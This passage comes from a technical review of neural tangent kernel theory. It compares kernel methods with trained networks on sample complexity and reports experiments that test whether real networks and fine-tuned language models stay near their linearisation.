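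However, the printed proof does not quite support this exponent. A ReLU network needs a norm proportional to the square of the frequency to represent a wave, and E and colleagues define their class of waves accordingly. The amplitude is then only Q/k², and the argument gives a bound of order Q/(d² n^(2/d)). Ignoring constants, this bound is 0.0006 for d = 20 and n = 1,000,000, which is below n^(−1/2) = 0.001, and it exceeds n^(−1/2) only beyond about 3.2 million examples. The curse of dimensionality remains, since halving this weaker bound still takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

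The lower bound also applies to the real network if the network is wide enough and its output weights start small enough for it to stay close to the random-feature model. The bound holds at every training time, so early stopping cannot avoid it. The regularised network in the comparison minimises a penalised loss over all the weights, but the theorem does not show that gradient descent finds that minimum. The worst target depends on the training inputs and the initial weights, so the theorem rules out a kernel that is good on all of Barron space but does not identify a particular function on which kernels fail.

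### The polynomial degree that a kernel can reach

For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the limit on polynomial degree applies to each individual target. With n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), a kernel method learns only the target's polynomial part of degree ℓ. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any kernel that depends only on the inner product of the two inputs. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network has this form at any depth if the weights start as independent Gaussians with mean zero and the same variance within each layer.

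The limit holds for every predictor of the form Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i), even if someone who knows the target chooses the coefficients. Kernel ridge regression reaches this limit with any small enough penalty, even one so small that the predictor nearly fits the noisy labels.

The proof treats the training inputs as hidden weights. K(x, x_i) is a function of x·x_i, just as the output of a neuron is a function of x·w_r. A kernel predictor is therefore a random-feature model with n neurons, so a limit on what n random neurons can represent also applies to the kernel predictor.

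With d = 100 and n = 100,000, ℓ is 2. The theorem therefore suggests that a kernel does no better than predicting zero on the target x₁³ − 3x₁ when inputs are scaled to length √d.

The cut-off is less sharp at this size than in the limit. The functions K(·, x_i) span at most n dimensions. Since neither the kernel nor the input distribution favours any direction, their span captures on average the same share of every harmonic of a given degree. That share is at most n divided by the number of independent harmonics:

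| Degree | Independent harmonics for d = 100 | Largest average share with 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 5,049 | 100% |
| 3 | 171,600 | 58% |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 2.3% |

There are about d³/6 cubic harmonics rather than d³, so 100,000 examples are not negligible in comparison. The 58% is the most that ideal coefficients can capture, and a fit to actual labels captures less. At degree 4, even this maximum is close to zero.

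The number of neurons also limits which functions a model can fit, but less strictly for tangent features than for random features. In 100 dimensions, 1,000 neurons give a random-feature model 1,000 coefficients, enough only for linear functions, while the tangent features of their hidden weights have 100,000 coefficients and can fit quadratic functions. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this using least squares with a shifted ReLU. Random features did not beat a constant prediction on a simple quadratic target in 20 to 100 dimensions. Tangent features learned the quadratic but failed on a cubic in 30 and 50 dimensions. A network with hidden weights along the coordinate axes did much better on the cubic, but the experimenters had used their knowledge of the target to choose those weights.

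### One neuron as the target

Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that, for suitable activations, gradient descent on a single neuron learns a target of the same form, σ(w·x) with an unknown direction w, from about d log d examples. Its error with n examples is of order (d log d)/n. A kernel's error on the same target stays above a positive constant as long as n is below some fixed power of d.

That constant can be small. For a ReLU neuron, the high-dimensional limit makes x·w a standard Gaussian number, and the share of the neuron's variance that polynomials cannot explain follows from its expansion in Hermite polynomials:

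| Sample size | Degree the kernel can reach | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Between d and d² | 1 | 27% |
| Between d² and d⁴ | 2 or 3 | 3.3% |
| Between d⁴ and d⁶ | 4 or 5 | 1.4% |

The ReLU function has no cubic part, so the kernel does not improve when n passes d³. With d = 100 and n = 100,000, the kernel's mean squared error is about 0.011 and the network's figure, (d log d)/n, is 0.005 before constants, so the two methods may be hard to tell apart at this sample size. With 100 million examples, the network's figure falls to 0.000005, while the kernel is only beginning to learn the quartic part.

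By the same reasoning, a kernel has positive error on any fixed non-polynomial function of a few directions, while a small network can approximate such functions to any accuracy. Ghorbani and colleagues say they know of no general result showing that gradient descent finds the right network, although they expect that it does for some of these functions.

### Too few neurons for a quadratic target

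Some separations arise from having too few neurons rather than too few examples. In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) compare training only the output weights, training a linearised network, and training all the weights, for networks with the activation σ(t) = t². The task is either to fit an unknown quadratic function of Gaussian inputs or to tell apart two Gaussian classes. With fewer neurons than input dimensions, the gap in prediction risk between the three methods can be arbitrarily large.

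The target (b·x)² shows why. Let b have length 1, and take d = 100, 50 neurons and unlimited data.

The full network needs only one neuron, with its weight vector along b.

Linearising the network in its hidden weights gives the functions Σ_r (w_r·x)(c_r·x), with trainable vectors c_r. These can fit all of a quadratic function except the part that involves only directions orthogonal to all 50 initial weight vectors. About half of the squared length of b lies in those directions, so the linearised network cannot fit about (½)² = 25% of the target's variance.

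The random-feature model has 50 coefficients for a space of 5,049 quadratic harmonics and captures about 1%.

With at least 100 neurons, the initial weight vectors span the whole space, so the linearised network can represent the whole target. Ghorbani and colleagues accordingly find that linearised and full training both reach zero risk above this width. The gap between them exists only in narrower networks, so it is not evidence against kernels at the widths that the comparison theorems require.

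### One gradient step on the features

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, isolate the effect of a single update to the hidden weights. They assume the following:

- The inputs are Gaussian, and the sample size and width both grow in proportion to d.
- The target is σ*(β·x), a function of one direction β, with a non-zero linear part.
- The activation is smooth, with mean zero and a non-zero linear part. The output carries an extra factor of 1/√m, as in the mean-field scaling.
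- Training takes one gradient step on the hidden weights, then fits the output weights by ridge regression on a fresh sample of the same size.

When n is proportional to d, kernels can learn only the linear part of the target. This holds for the random-feature model, the tangent features and a broad class of kernels that depend only on inner products or distances.

The gradient for the hidden weights is approximately a rank-one matrix, so all neurons move along nearly the same line, by amounts proportional to their output weights. The direction of this line is given by the average of the training inputs weighted by their labels. If the target has a linear part, this average points roughly along β, so a single step gives many neurons a component in the relevant direction.

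The effect depends on the step size. If each neuron moves only a small fraction of its initial length, ridge regression does better on the new features than on the random ones, but still no better than the best linear function. For odd activations, Ba and colleagues prove that this bound holds after any fixed number of such steps. They also show that the improvement from one step vanishes as the width becomes much larger than d, which is consistent with the comparison theorems.

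With a step √m times larger, each neuron moves by about its own initial length. A neuron whose output weight has the right size then computes σ(κ β·x + ξ), where κ depends on the movement and ξ comes from the initial weights and is approximately Gaussian. Averaging many such neurons removes the randomness in ξ and leaves a smooth function of β·x. If the activation and target are both the error function erf, the average of erf(κt + ξ) is erf(κt/√3), so averaging neurons with κ = √3 reproduces the target exactly.

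In this case the network's error after one large step is at most of order d/n, once n/d exceeds some constant. A kernel's mean squared error is at least 0.040, however large n/d is. The target's variance is 0.465, so a linear function explains 91% of it, and the network's advantage comes from the remaining 9%. If the constant in front of d/n were 1, the network's error bound would fall below the kernel's lower bound at about 25 examples per dimension.

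Ba and colleagues prove a separation for tanh as well, but not for every pair of activation and target. Their general bound includes ten times the error of the best such average of neurons, and this term can exceed the kernel's error. One gradient step also gives no improvement on a target such as (β·x)² − 1, because the target's linear part is zero, so the weighted average of the inputs contains only noise.

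### Rates for every estimator that is linear in the labels

The results with growing d show which part of a target a kernel misses, but not how fast the error falls with n in a fixed dimension. Two papers compare these rates for trained networks and for all linear estimators. A linear estimator has the form

f̂(x) = Σ_i y_i φ_i(x_1, …, x_n, x),

where the functions φ_i can depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Kernel ridge regression with any kernel qualifies, as do early stopping at a fixed time and averaging over nearest neighbours. If the labels determine the penalty or stopping time, the predictor is no longer linear in this sense.

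For fixed inputs, a linear estimator's expected prediction is linear in the target, and the variance from label noise does not depend on the target. The expected squared error is therefore a convex function of the target, so the error at an average of targets is at most the largest error at those targets. This means that a linear estimator's worst-case error over a class of functions is the same as its worst-case error over all averages of those functions. The lower bound for linear estimators is proved for the averages and therefore also applies to the original class.

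Averaging small networks can produce a much more complicated network. The average of two networks with m neurons each can have 2m neurons, and averaging more of them can produce a network of any width.

Akiyama and Suzuki (2022), in *Excess Risk of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks in Teacher-Student Settings*, apply this to targets that are ReLU networks with m ≤ d neurons. The inputs are uniform on the sphere, the noise is bounded, and the hidden weight vectors must not be close to linearly dependent. No linear estimator then has a worst-case excess risk that falls faster than about

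n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)).

If a trained network has the same number of neurons, m, as the target, its excess risk is at most of order m⁵ (log n)/n, times a factor that depends on how close the hidden weights are to linear dependence. With d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, the rate for linear estimators is 0.0005. Ignoring constants, the network's rate is 0.00001 for m = 1 and above 1 for m = 10.

Training has two phases. The first adds random noise to every update and penalises large weights, until each neuron is near one of the target's. The second uses plain gradient descent on the hidden weights, which converges quickly because the loss is strongly convex near the solution. The network can be narrow, and the argument does not rely on its weights staying near their starting values.

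The theorem requires n to be at least d exp(m²d), with unspecified polynomial factors set to 1. For d = 10, this is about 220,000 with one neuron and about 10^435 with ten. Akiyama and Suzuki describe the computation as polynomial, yet the number of steps in the first phase contains a factor of exp(m²β), where β is the inverse of the noise level and of order d². For d = 10 and one neuron, the first phase takes about 10^45 steps. In their experiment, with d = m = 10, they used 1,000 examples and 1,000 noisy steps, and the test error then fell rapidly in the second phase. The method may therefore need far fewer examples and steps than the theorem requires, but the experiment did not include a kernel method.

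The lower bound is also too weak to support Akiyama and Suzuki's conclusion that linear estimators suffer from the curse of dimensionality. It proves that kernel methods converge more slowly than 1/n, but the exponent only falls towards ½ as d grows, and n^(−1/2) is a respectable rate in any dimension. A result such as the one on polynomial degrees is needed to show that kernel methods deteriorate badly with dimension.

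The earlier paper *Benefit of deep learning with non-convex noisy gradient descent* (Suzuki and Akiyama, 2020) allows targets with infinitely many neurons whose contributions shrink at a given rate. Noisy gradient descent with a ridge penalty again achieves a faster worst-case rate than any linear estimator, especially in high dimension. According to Akiyama and Suzuki, that analysis requires a smooth activation and exponentially growing computing time.

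### When a fixed kernel does as well

Kernel predictors are at little disadvantage when the target is a generic polynomial of low degree. A quadratic function in 100 dimensions has 5,150 coefficients. If these are unrelated, no method can determine them from far fewer examples than that, and a kernel learns them once n is well above d² = 10,000. A trained network has an advantage on quadratics only if the target has a simpler description, such as (b·x)², which has 100 unknown numbers. Kernel least squares also has a good rate in any dimension if the regression function has moderate norm in the kernel's RKHS.

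Kernels can also benefit when the inputs themselves are low-dimensional. If inputs with 100 coordinates all lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, a kernel that depends only on inner products gives the same predictions as it would on the 10 coordinates within the subspace. There are 210 cubic harmonics in 10 dimensions, compared with 171,600 in 100 dimensions, so 100,000 examples are ample for learning cubics and polynomials several degrees higher.

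A kernel of this kind can do poorly even when the target depends on few directions. If the inputs fill all 100 dimensions evenly, the kernel weights every direction equally, so fitting the cubic part of the target requires estimating coefficients for all 171,600 cubic harmonics, even if the target depends on only one coordinate.

Real inputs tend to fall between these extremes. Suppose the target depends on 10 of 100 independent coordinates. If these 10 carry 90% of the average squared length of an input, their contribution to the inner product x·x' has a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.01 for the other 90. The kernel then depends almost entirely on the relevant coordinates. If all coordinates have equal variance, the standard deviations are 0.03 and 0.09, so the kernel depends mostly on the irrelevant coordinates.

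Ghorbani and colleagues suggested that random features might adapt to the dimension of the inputs, and Suzuki and Akiyama report that the same group confirmed this for the approximation error in 2020. So a network's advantage should be largest when the inputs vary in many directions that do not matter for the label. If the relevant directions are known in advance, one can draw the random features within them, so that the kernel method works in the smaller dimension.

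### Kernel methods that learn their directions

A method can learn the relevant directions and still use a kernel for everything else. Follain and Bach (2025), in *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation*, build predictors as averages of functions g(w·x), each of which depends on the input through a single direction w. For a given set of directions, the functions g come from kernel ridge regression with the kernel

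K(x, x') = E_w[k(w·x, w·x')],

where k(a, b) is the smaller of |a| and |b| if a and b have the same sign and zero otherwise. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions. If the directions stayed uniformly distributed, K would depend only on x·x' for inputs on a sphere, and the limit on polynomial degree would apply. Learning the distribution of w removes that obstacle.

The penalty on each function g is the square root of the integral of its squared slope. A target that depends on only one direction, with slope at most 1 over a range of length 2, therefore has a norm of at most √2, regardless of the input dimension d. But the RKHS of the ReLU tangent kernel contains only functions with about d/2 derivatives, which excludes a function with a single kink when d exceeds 3.

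With n examples in d dimensions, the risk of the regularised predictor exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most the smaller of √(d/n) and n^(−1/6), up to logarithms and constants. For 100,000 examples in 100 dimensions, √(d/n) is 0.03. Above about 2,150 dimensions, n^(−1/6) = 0.15 is smaller, and the bound no longer depends on d. The rate of kernel ridge regression does not improve when the target has few relevant directions, unless the target lies in the kernel's RKHS.

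In experiments on simulated and real data, the method predicted better than kernel ridge regression and compared well with a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The rate applies to the exact minimiser of the penalised loss over infinitely many directions. In practice, gradient descent adjusts a finite number of directions on a non-convex loss, and Follain and Bach support this step with heuristic arguments and experiments.

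## Testing whether a real network is in the linearised regime

The widths in the theorems are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the only way to find out whether a particular network stays close to its linearisation is to measure. Researchers use four tests:

| Test | Result in the linearised regime | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Train the linearised network on the same data | Both networks make nearly the same predictions on new inputs | Different predictors can have equal test errors, and the linearised network may train too slowly to fit the data |
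| Track the weights and the kernel during training | The final kernel is close to the initial one | A summary such as the trace can stay constant while the kernel changes |
| Multiply the output by a large factor α | The predictions hardly change | A large α can make training too slow to fit the data |
| Train on more and more data | The error falls at the same rate for the network and the kernel | Different predictors can share a rate |

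### Comparing predictions as well as errors

For a fair comparison, the network and its linearisation start from the same random weights and train on the same examples for the same time. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the linearised regime as one where the typical difference between the two predictions on new inputs is much smaller than the predictions themselves. By the triangle inequality, the two risks are then close.

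Two predictors with the same excess risk can still make different predictions. Suppose one predictor is 0.1 too high at every input and another is 0.1 too low. Both have an excess risk of 0.005, but their predictions differ by 0.2 everywhere. Two classifiers that are each right on 77% of images can disagree on as many as 46% of them.

A difference between the two networks that is small relative to their output can also be too large for a sharp risk bound. If predictions have a typical size of 1 and the networks differ by 0.05, half the squared difference is 0.00125. That is about twice the excess risk of 0.0006 that the kernel method could reach in an earlier example, so the comparison would not show that the trained network reaches 0.0006 too.

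*Lazy vs hasty* (2022) compares linearised and ordinary convolutional networks at equal training loss. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had a lower loss on easy examples and a higher loss on difficult ones. When some labels were noisy, the ordinary network began to memorise the noisy labels later than the linearised one and reached a higher test accuracy.

### Early results on CIFAR-10

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, have tangent kernels of their own. In 2019 these kernels became practical to compute exactly. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, compared them with networks of 1,024 channels per layer. Both used squared loss, without data augmentation, batch normalisation or weight decay. Some of the networks ended with global average pooling, which averages each channel over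 all positions before the output. The test accuracies in per cent were:

| Layers | Plain network | Its kernel | Pooled network | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The kernel is more accurate than the plain network up to six layers and less accurate from eleven layers on. Adding layers improves the plain network by almost 16 points and barely affects its kernel. The two accuracies must be about equal at some depth between six and eleven layers, but only because two very different curves cross there.

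The amount of data can also change which predictor is more accurate. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), a 14-layer convolutional kernel reached 36.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 320 training images, compared with 33.15% for a standard 34-layer network. The kernel's lead was about one percentage point with 640 images, and the network could overtake it with 1,280.

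These comparisons use the limiting kernel, which differs from a finite network in two ways: its features are fixed, and it does not depend on a random draw of weights. To separate the two effects, one can average many networks trained from different initial weights. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, did this on CIFAR-10 with squared loss and small steps. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. The accuracies below are for the scaling that leads to the tangent kernel, rounded to whole per cents:

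| Architecture | One network | Average of 64 | One linearised network | Average of 64 linearised | Limiting kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46 | 58 | 49 | 58 | 58 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 61 | 71 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
| Convolutional, pooled | 81 | 85 | about 70 | – | 77 |

Averaging removes the whole 12-point gap between the fully connected network and its kernel. The gap came mainly from the random initial weights, and the results are consistent with a nearly linearised network. The averaged convolutional networks outperform their kernels, so the features they learned in training probably matter.

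The convolutional network without pooling also shows how a single accuracy can mislead. With the untrained output subtracted from the predictions, a single ordinary network reaches 58.1% and a single linearised network 58.9%. Without that subtraction, the averages of 64 networks are 71% for ordinary networks and 65% for linearised ones.

Ordinary training practices widen the difference. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and early stopping together raised the unpooled network from 61% to 76%, well above its kernel. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas a ridge penalty on the linearised network pulls them towards their starting values. A network can therefore pass the test in a simplified training run but fail it under the settings used in practice.

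### Rescaling the output

Multiplying the output by α pushes any suitable model towards its linearisation, so increasing α should have little effect on a model already in the linearised regime. Dividing the loss by α² keeps the training speed comparable, and subtracting the untrained output prevents α from magnifying it.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, applied this test to VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They raised α from 1 to 10 million by factors of ten. As α increased, accuracy dropped substantially and then levelled off. They also measured the share of neurons that were active on the same inputs before and after training, which is a useful check for ReLU networks because a neuron that does not switch adds little to the linearisation error. The share was high at large α, which suggests those networks were effectively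 linearised.

In a further experiment they widened two networks seven- or eightfold and trained each normally and with α = 10 million:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The standard networks were clearly not in the linearised regime. But feature learning accounts for only part of the gaps of 28 and 34 points, because the linearised networks were far from fitting their training data.

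The cause was the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues. For 500 images and ten outputs, the VGG kernel matrix has 5,000 eigenvalues. The ten largest were about ten times larger than the rest, which declined roughly as 1/i, where i is the eigenvalue's rank. Gradient descent fits directions with small eigenvalues slowly, so the linearised model still hadn't learned most of the labels' finer structure when training stopped. Lee and colleagues had the same difficulty with networks with pooling. Even after more than 10 million steps, the linearised version reached less than 90% accuracy on the training data and about 70% on new images. Solving the limiting kernel's equations directly avoids slow training and gives 77% accuracy on new images, compared with 81% for the single network. That four-point gap is a fairer estimate for this architecture, although it compares the network with the infinite-width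 limit rather than with its own linearisation.

### Measuring movement

The distance the weights travel is more informative when measured relative to the length of the initial weights. With the factor 1/√m in front of the network, each of the m neurons moves by only about 1/√m, so the total distance is about 1 at every width. The initial weights have length about √(md), where d is the number of inputs, so the relative distance shrinks as the width grows and is 0.1% for 10,000 neurons and 100 inputs.

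Movement in a whole hidden layer also does not prove that the network has left the linearised regime. According to *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), single hidden neurons stop changing as the width grows, but the full hidden layers keep evolving even in the infinite-width limit. Earlier work had looked only at single neurons.

The kernel is a better guide because it determines how errors change the predictions. After some training, one recomputes the tangent features at the current weights and takes their inner products on a fixed set of inputs. The size of the change relative to the initial kernel matrix directly measures drift.

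Coarser summaries of the kernel, such as its trace or eigenvalues, can stay the same even when the kernel drifts. For example, if training swaps the diagonal entries of the two-input kernel matrix diag(2, 1), the trace is still 3 and the eigenvalues are still 2 and 1. But the network now learns the second input's label twice as fast as the first's, instead of half as fast, and the matrix has changed by 63% in Frobenius norm (√2 relative to √5).

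### One network diagnosed from start to finish

*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) reports enough measurements of one network to diagnose whether it is in the linearised regime. The network is convolutional, has 64 channels in its first layer, and is trained to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. The labels are ±1 and the loss is squared error. Vyas et al. trained the network, the finite-width kernel method and the limiting kernel method with the same optimiser, and stopped each at its lowest test error.

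The untrained network does not output zero, while both kernel methods start from the zero function, so a difference in their errors could be an artefact of the starting output. Subtracting the untrained output changed the network's error from 15.04% to 15.01% with 500 training images and from 4.12% to 4.15% with 64,000. The starting output therefore does not explain any sizeable difference between the network and the kernel methods.

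The next step is to compare the test errors of the network and the limiting kernel. The network beats the kernel only when there are many training images. Near the point where their error curves cross, this comparison would have shown no difference between them.

The rate at which the errors fall is more informative. Vyas and colleagues fitted the formula A(1/n + c)^b to each predictor's test error, where c allows for an error that more data cannot remove. If c is negligible, halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data:

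| Predictor | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Limiting kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Finite-width kernel | 0.185 | 42 times |

The fitted exponents depend on the formula, so the raw errors provide a useful check. From 500 to 64,000 images, the network's error fell from 15.04% to 4.12%, an average exponent of 0.267. With a positive c, the limiting kernel's fitted curve cannot fall with an exponent above 0.213, so the difference in rates remains.

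The result also holds under moderate changes in training. The network's exponent was 0.333 with steps three times larger, 0.262 with steps ten times smaller, and 0.294 with full gradient descent. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. On a second task, deciding whether the digit in a photograph of a house number is odd or even, the exponents were 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the limiting kernel and 0.19 for the finite-width kernel.

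Refitting a network's kernel during training can help show when the network leaves the linearised regime. While training a network on 64,000 images, Vyas and colleagues repeatedly took its current kernel, fitted it afresh to all the training data, and measured the fitted kernel's test error. This error hardly changed for about the first 140 updates, or half a pass through the data, and the network behaved much like the initial kernel method. After that the network diverged from the initial kernel method, and the refitted kernel's test error kept falling until the measurements ended, at 32 passes.

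Earlier studies had reported that the kernel changes quickly for a few passes and then slows down. Vyas and colleagues found no such slowdown when they plotted both error and time on logarithmic scales. The choice of scale strongly affects whether a slowdown is visible. If the error falls like t^(−0.3), it drops by 19% between passes 1 and 2 and by another 19% between passes 16 and 32. Between passes 16 and 17 it drops by less than 2%, which looks almost flat on a plot with linear axes.

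When fitted to the same n images on which the network was trained, the final kernel performs about as well as the network, and in that sense it accounts for the network's advantage. But no single trained kernel does this at all sample sizes. When fitted to only 500 images, a kernel from a network trained on m images kept improving as m rose to about a million. Kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images had exponents of just 0.103 and 0.097 when fitted to varying amounts of data. Both are lower than the initial kernel's exponent, and the 64,000-image kernel had the lower exponent of the two despite being more accurate. Presumably such a kernel already contains much of the information that further examples would add. An exponent therefore has to be read together with the level of the error.

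The remaining possible explanation for the network's advantage is its step size. With steps 1,000 times smaller, the network's exponent dropped to 0.204, between those of the two kernels. Much of the advantage may therefore depend on large steps, which theorems about gradient flow do not cover. Some of it may not, because on a small artificial problem, where even smaller steps were feasible, the network's error settled below that of both kernels.

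This network is close to its linearisation for about half a pass through the data and far from it by the time it predicts best. The changing kernel and the different rates are enough to support this conclusion, although nobody rescaled the network's output or published its image-by-image disagreement with the linearised network.

None of this contradicts a comparison theorem, which guarantees only that a network stays close to the kernel predictor if it is wide enough for its data and training time. The width in Zhou and colleagues' theorem for smooth deep networks is d n^2.5, or about 10^12 times d for 64,000 examples, and the theorem does not cover convolutional networks. For the widest networks, the experiments agree with the theory. With the number of images fixed at 4,000, the error first fell as the network widened and then rose towards that of the limiting kernel. But the failed test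 means that the theorem is no longer relevant to this network, so the kernel's risk is not a guide to the network's risk, which may be lower or higher.

### The width at which kernel behaviour appears

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, looked for the width at which networks begin to resemble kernel methods. They trained fully connected networks with three and four layers on small training sets from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using the optimiser Adam and a classification loss. At each width they measured two properties of the kernel:

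- the growth of its trace between initialisation and the lowest test loss, divided by the initial trace;
- its effective rank at the lowest test loss, which is roughly the number of eigenvalues that matter. Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 4, and one dominant eigenvalue gives a value near 1.

The effective rank grew with width in narrow networks, then levelled off. At about the same width, the relative growth of the trace began to shrink. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret this width as the maximum for feature learning, and put it at about 500 neurons per layer for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

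"Maximum" is too strong a word for what they measured. Past the transition, the relative growth of the trace falls like m^(−0.8) in the shallower networks, so a tenfold increase in width still leaves 16% of that growth. The transition marks the width at which network behaviour starts to become more kernel-like. In the shallower network on CIFAR-10, the two measures did not change at the same width. Neither measure would detect the swapped kernel in the example above.

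The feed-forward layers of large language models are far wider than this. Nikolaou and colleagues cite 14,336 neurons for Mistral-7B and 18,432 to 73,728 for the Gemma series, and suggest that kernel-like behaviour may matter there too. They add that their widths do not carry over directly to other architectures and that larger datasets could shift the transition. Such a shift is plausible in theory because the bounds on the linearisation gap grow with training time, and more data usually means longer training. Results from fully connected networks on small image sets are therefore weak evidence about language models trained from scratch. Lavie and colleagues write in their 2026 review that networks in practice often operate far from the kernel limit.

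In the study, the test loss also fell with an exponent of about 0.5 both as the width grew and as the dataset grew, even though the kernel's effective rank rose with width and fell with more data. Equal exponents therefore don't show that the network changed internally in the same way.

### Measurements on transformers

Transformers have so many weights that their kernels are harder to measure. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel of a vision transformer on ten fixed training points over 800 passes through the data. The kernel approached a stable form within 50 to 200 passes and then hardly changed.

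This supports the linearised picture less than it may appear to, because the comparison theorems require the kernel to stay near its initial value, and here it settled only after changing. A fixed kernel could describe training from then on, but that kernel would depend on the data. The kernel was also computed on only ten points, and a 10 × 10 symmetric matrix has only 55 distinct entries. The result need not conflict with that of Vyas and colleagues, whose measurements stopped after 32 passes, before this transformer's kernel had settled.

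*The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) shows that the tangent kernel can be computed for language models. It computes the kernel of the hidden states in pretrained Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million weights, without storing the full matrix of derivatives. Two independent methods agreed to within a relative error of 0.0001. The kernels were computed only after pretraining, so they do not measure how far the kernel drifted during pretraining.

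### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

The linearised picture is most likely to hold when training starts from a model that is already good. Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a new task, often with few examples. If the model's initial errors on that task are small, its weights don't need to move far. In Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, if the initial errors are a tenth as large, the bound on the distance the weights travel is 10 times smaller and the bound on the difference from the linearised network is 100 times smaller.

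The statistical analysis is also simpler, because the pretrained weights do not depend on the fine-tuning examples and the tangent kernel at those weights is therefore fixed with respect to the new data. A proof can apply kernel least-squares bounds to it directly, without an infinite-width limit. The bounds still depend on how well this kernel suits the new task, and that depends on what the model learned in pretraining. The kernel analysis therefore describes fine-tuning but does not explain the earlier feature learning.

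Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea on 14 language tasks. They speak of kernel behaviour when two conditions hold:

- each update changes the output by approximately the amount that a first-order expansion at the current weights predicts;
- the tangent features stay approximately equal to those before fine-tuning.

The first condition holds for almost any smooth model if the steps are small enough, so it is weak evidence by itself. Together, the two conditions make training equivalent to fitting a predictor with a fixed kernel.

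Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel method performed well only when the task was posed with a meaningful prompt. To classify film reviews this way, one appends a phrase such as "It was" with a blank after it and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible", rather than placing a new output layer on top of the model. When the kernel method performed well, fixed-kernel dynamics could often describe the path of fine-tuning too, but they failed to do so on other tasks.

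They attribute the difference to the model's errors at the start of fine-tuning. The model learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, so with a suitable prompt a wide enough model may already be nearly right. They prove that fine-tuning can show kernel behaviour in the infinite-width limit if these initial errors vanish as the width grows. A model with a randomly initialised output layer cannot satisfy this condition, because its initial errors remain large however wide the pretrained model is.

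Language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's update according to past gradients. Early in training, and with small steps, Adam behaves approximately as if it used only the sign of each derivative. The corresponding kernel multiplies the derivatives at one input by the signs of the derivatives at the other and adds the products. If the derivatives are (3, 0.1) at one input and (0.1, 3) at another, the ordinary kernel gives 0.6 and the sign-based kernel gives 3.1. A network trained with Adam could therefore fail a test against the ordinary tangent kernel while following the sign-based one closely. Malladi and colleagues also cite a result that no kernel describes Adam in general, for example late in training with large batches.

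Malladi and colleagues report earlier work in which kernel regression at the pretrained weights came within six percentage points of fine-tuning on several image recognition tasks. The results are close enough for kernel regression to be useful for prediction, but too far apart for the two predictors to be the same.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) keep fine-tuning near the pretrained weights by adding a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from them. Without the penalty, their bound on the distance grows in proportion to the training time t. The penalty replaces t in the bound with (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ. For λ = 1 and t = 10, this makes the bound about a tenth as large.

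Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' guarantee for the predictions is weaker. For any fixed λ, their bound on the difference between the fine-tuned and linearised models grows in proportion to t over long runs. The bound is also positive for a model that is exactly linear in its weights, so it cannot be used to show that the two predictors agree closely. A strong penalty can also hurt performance on the task, as it did at λ = 50, the largest value they single out.

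Even so, the kernel can help choose how to fine-tune. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, and the user has to decide which layers to adapt. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found that, when linearisation was a good approximation, the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues before training correlated strongly with the adapted model's performance. A user could therefore compare choices of layers before training any of them. This correlation does not establish that the fine-tuned model is a kernel predictor.

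Theorists have begun to extend the comparison proofs to this setting. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel of networks containing transformer decoders stays stable during training from pretrained weights if the width and hidden dimension are large enough. Whether a given language model is large enough for its fine-tuning task still has to be measured, and the natural first step would be to compare its kernel on a few hundred fine-tuning examples before and after training.
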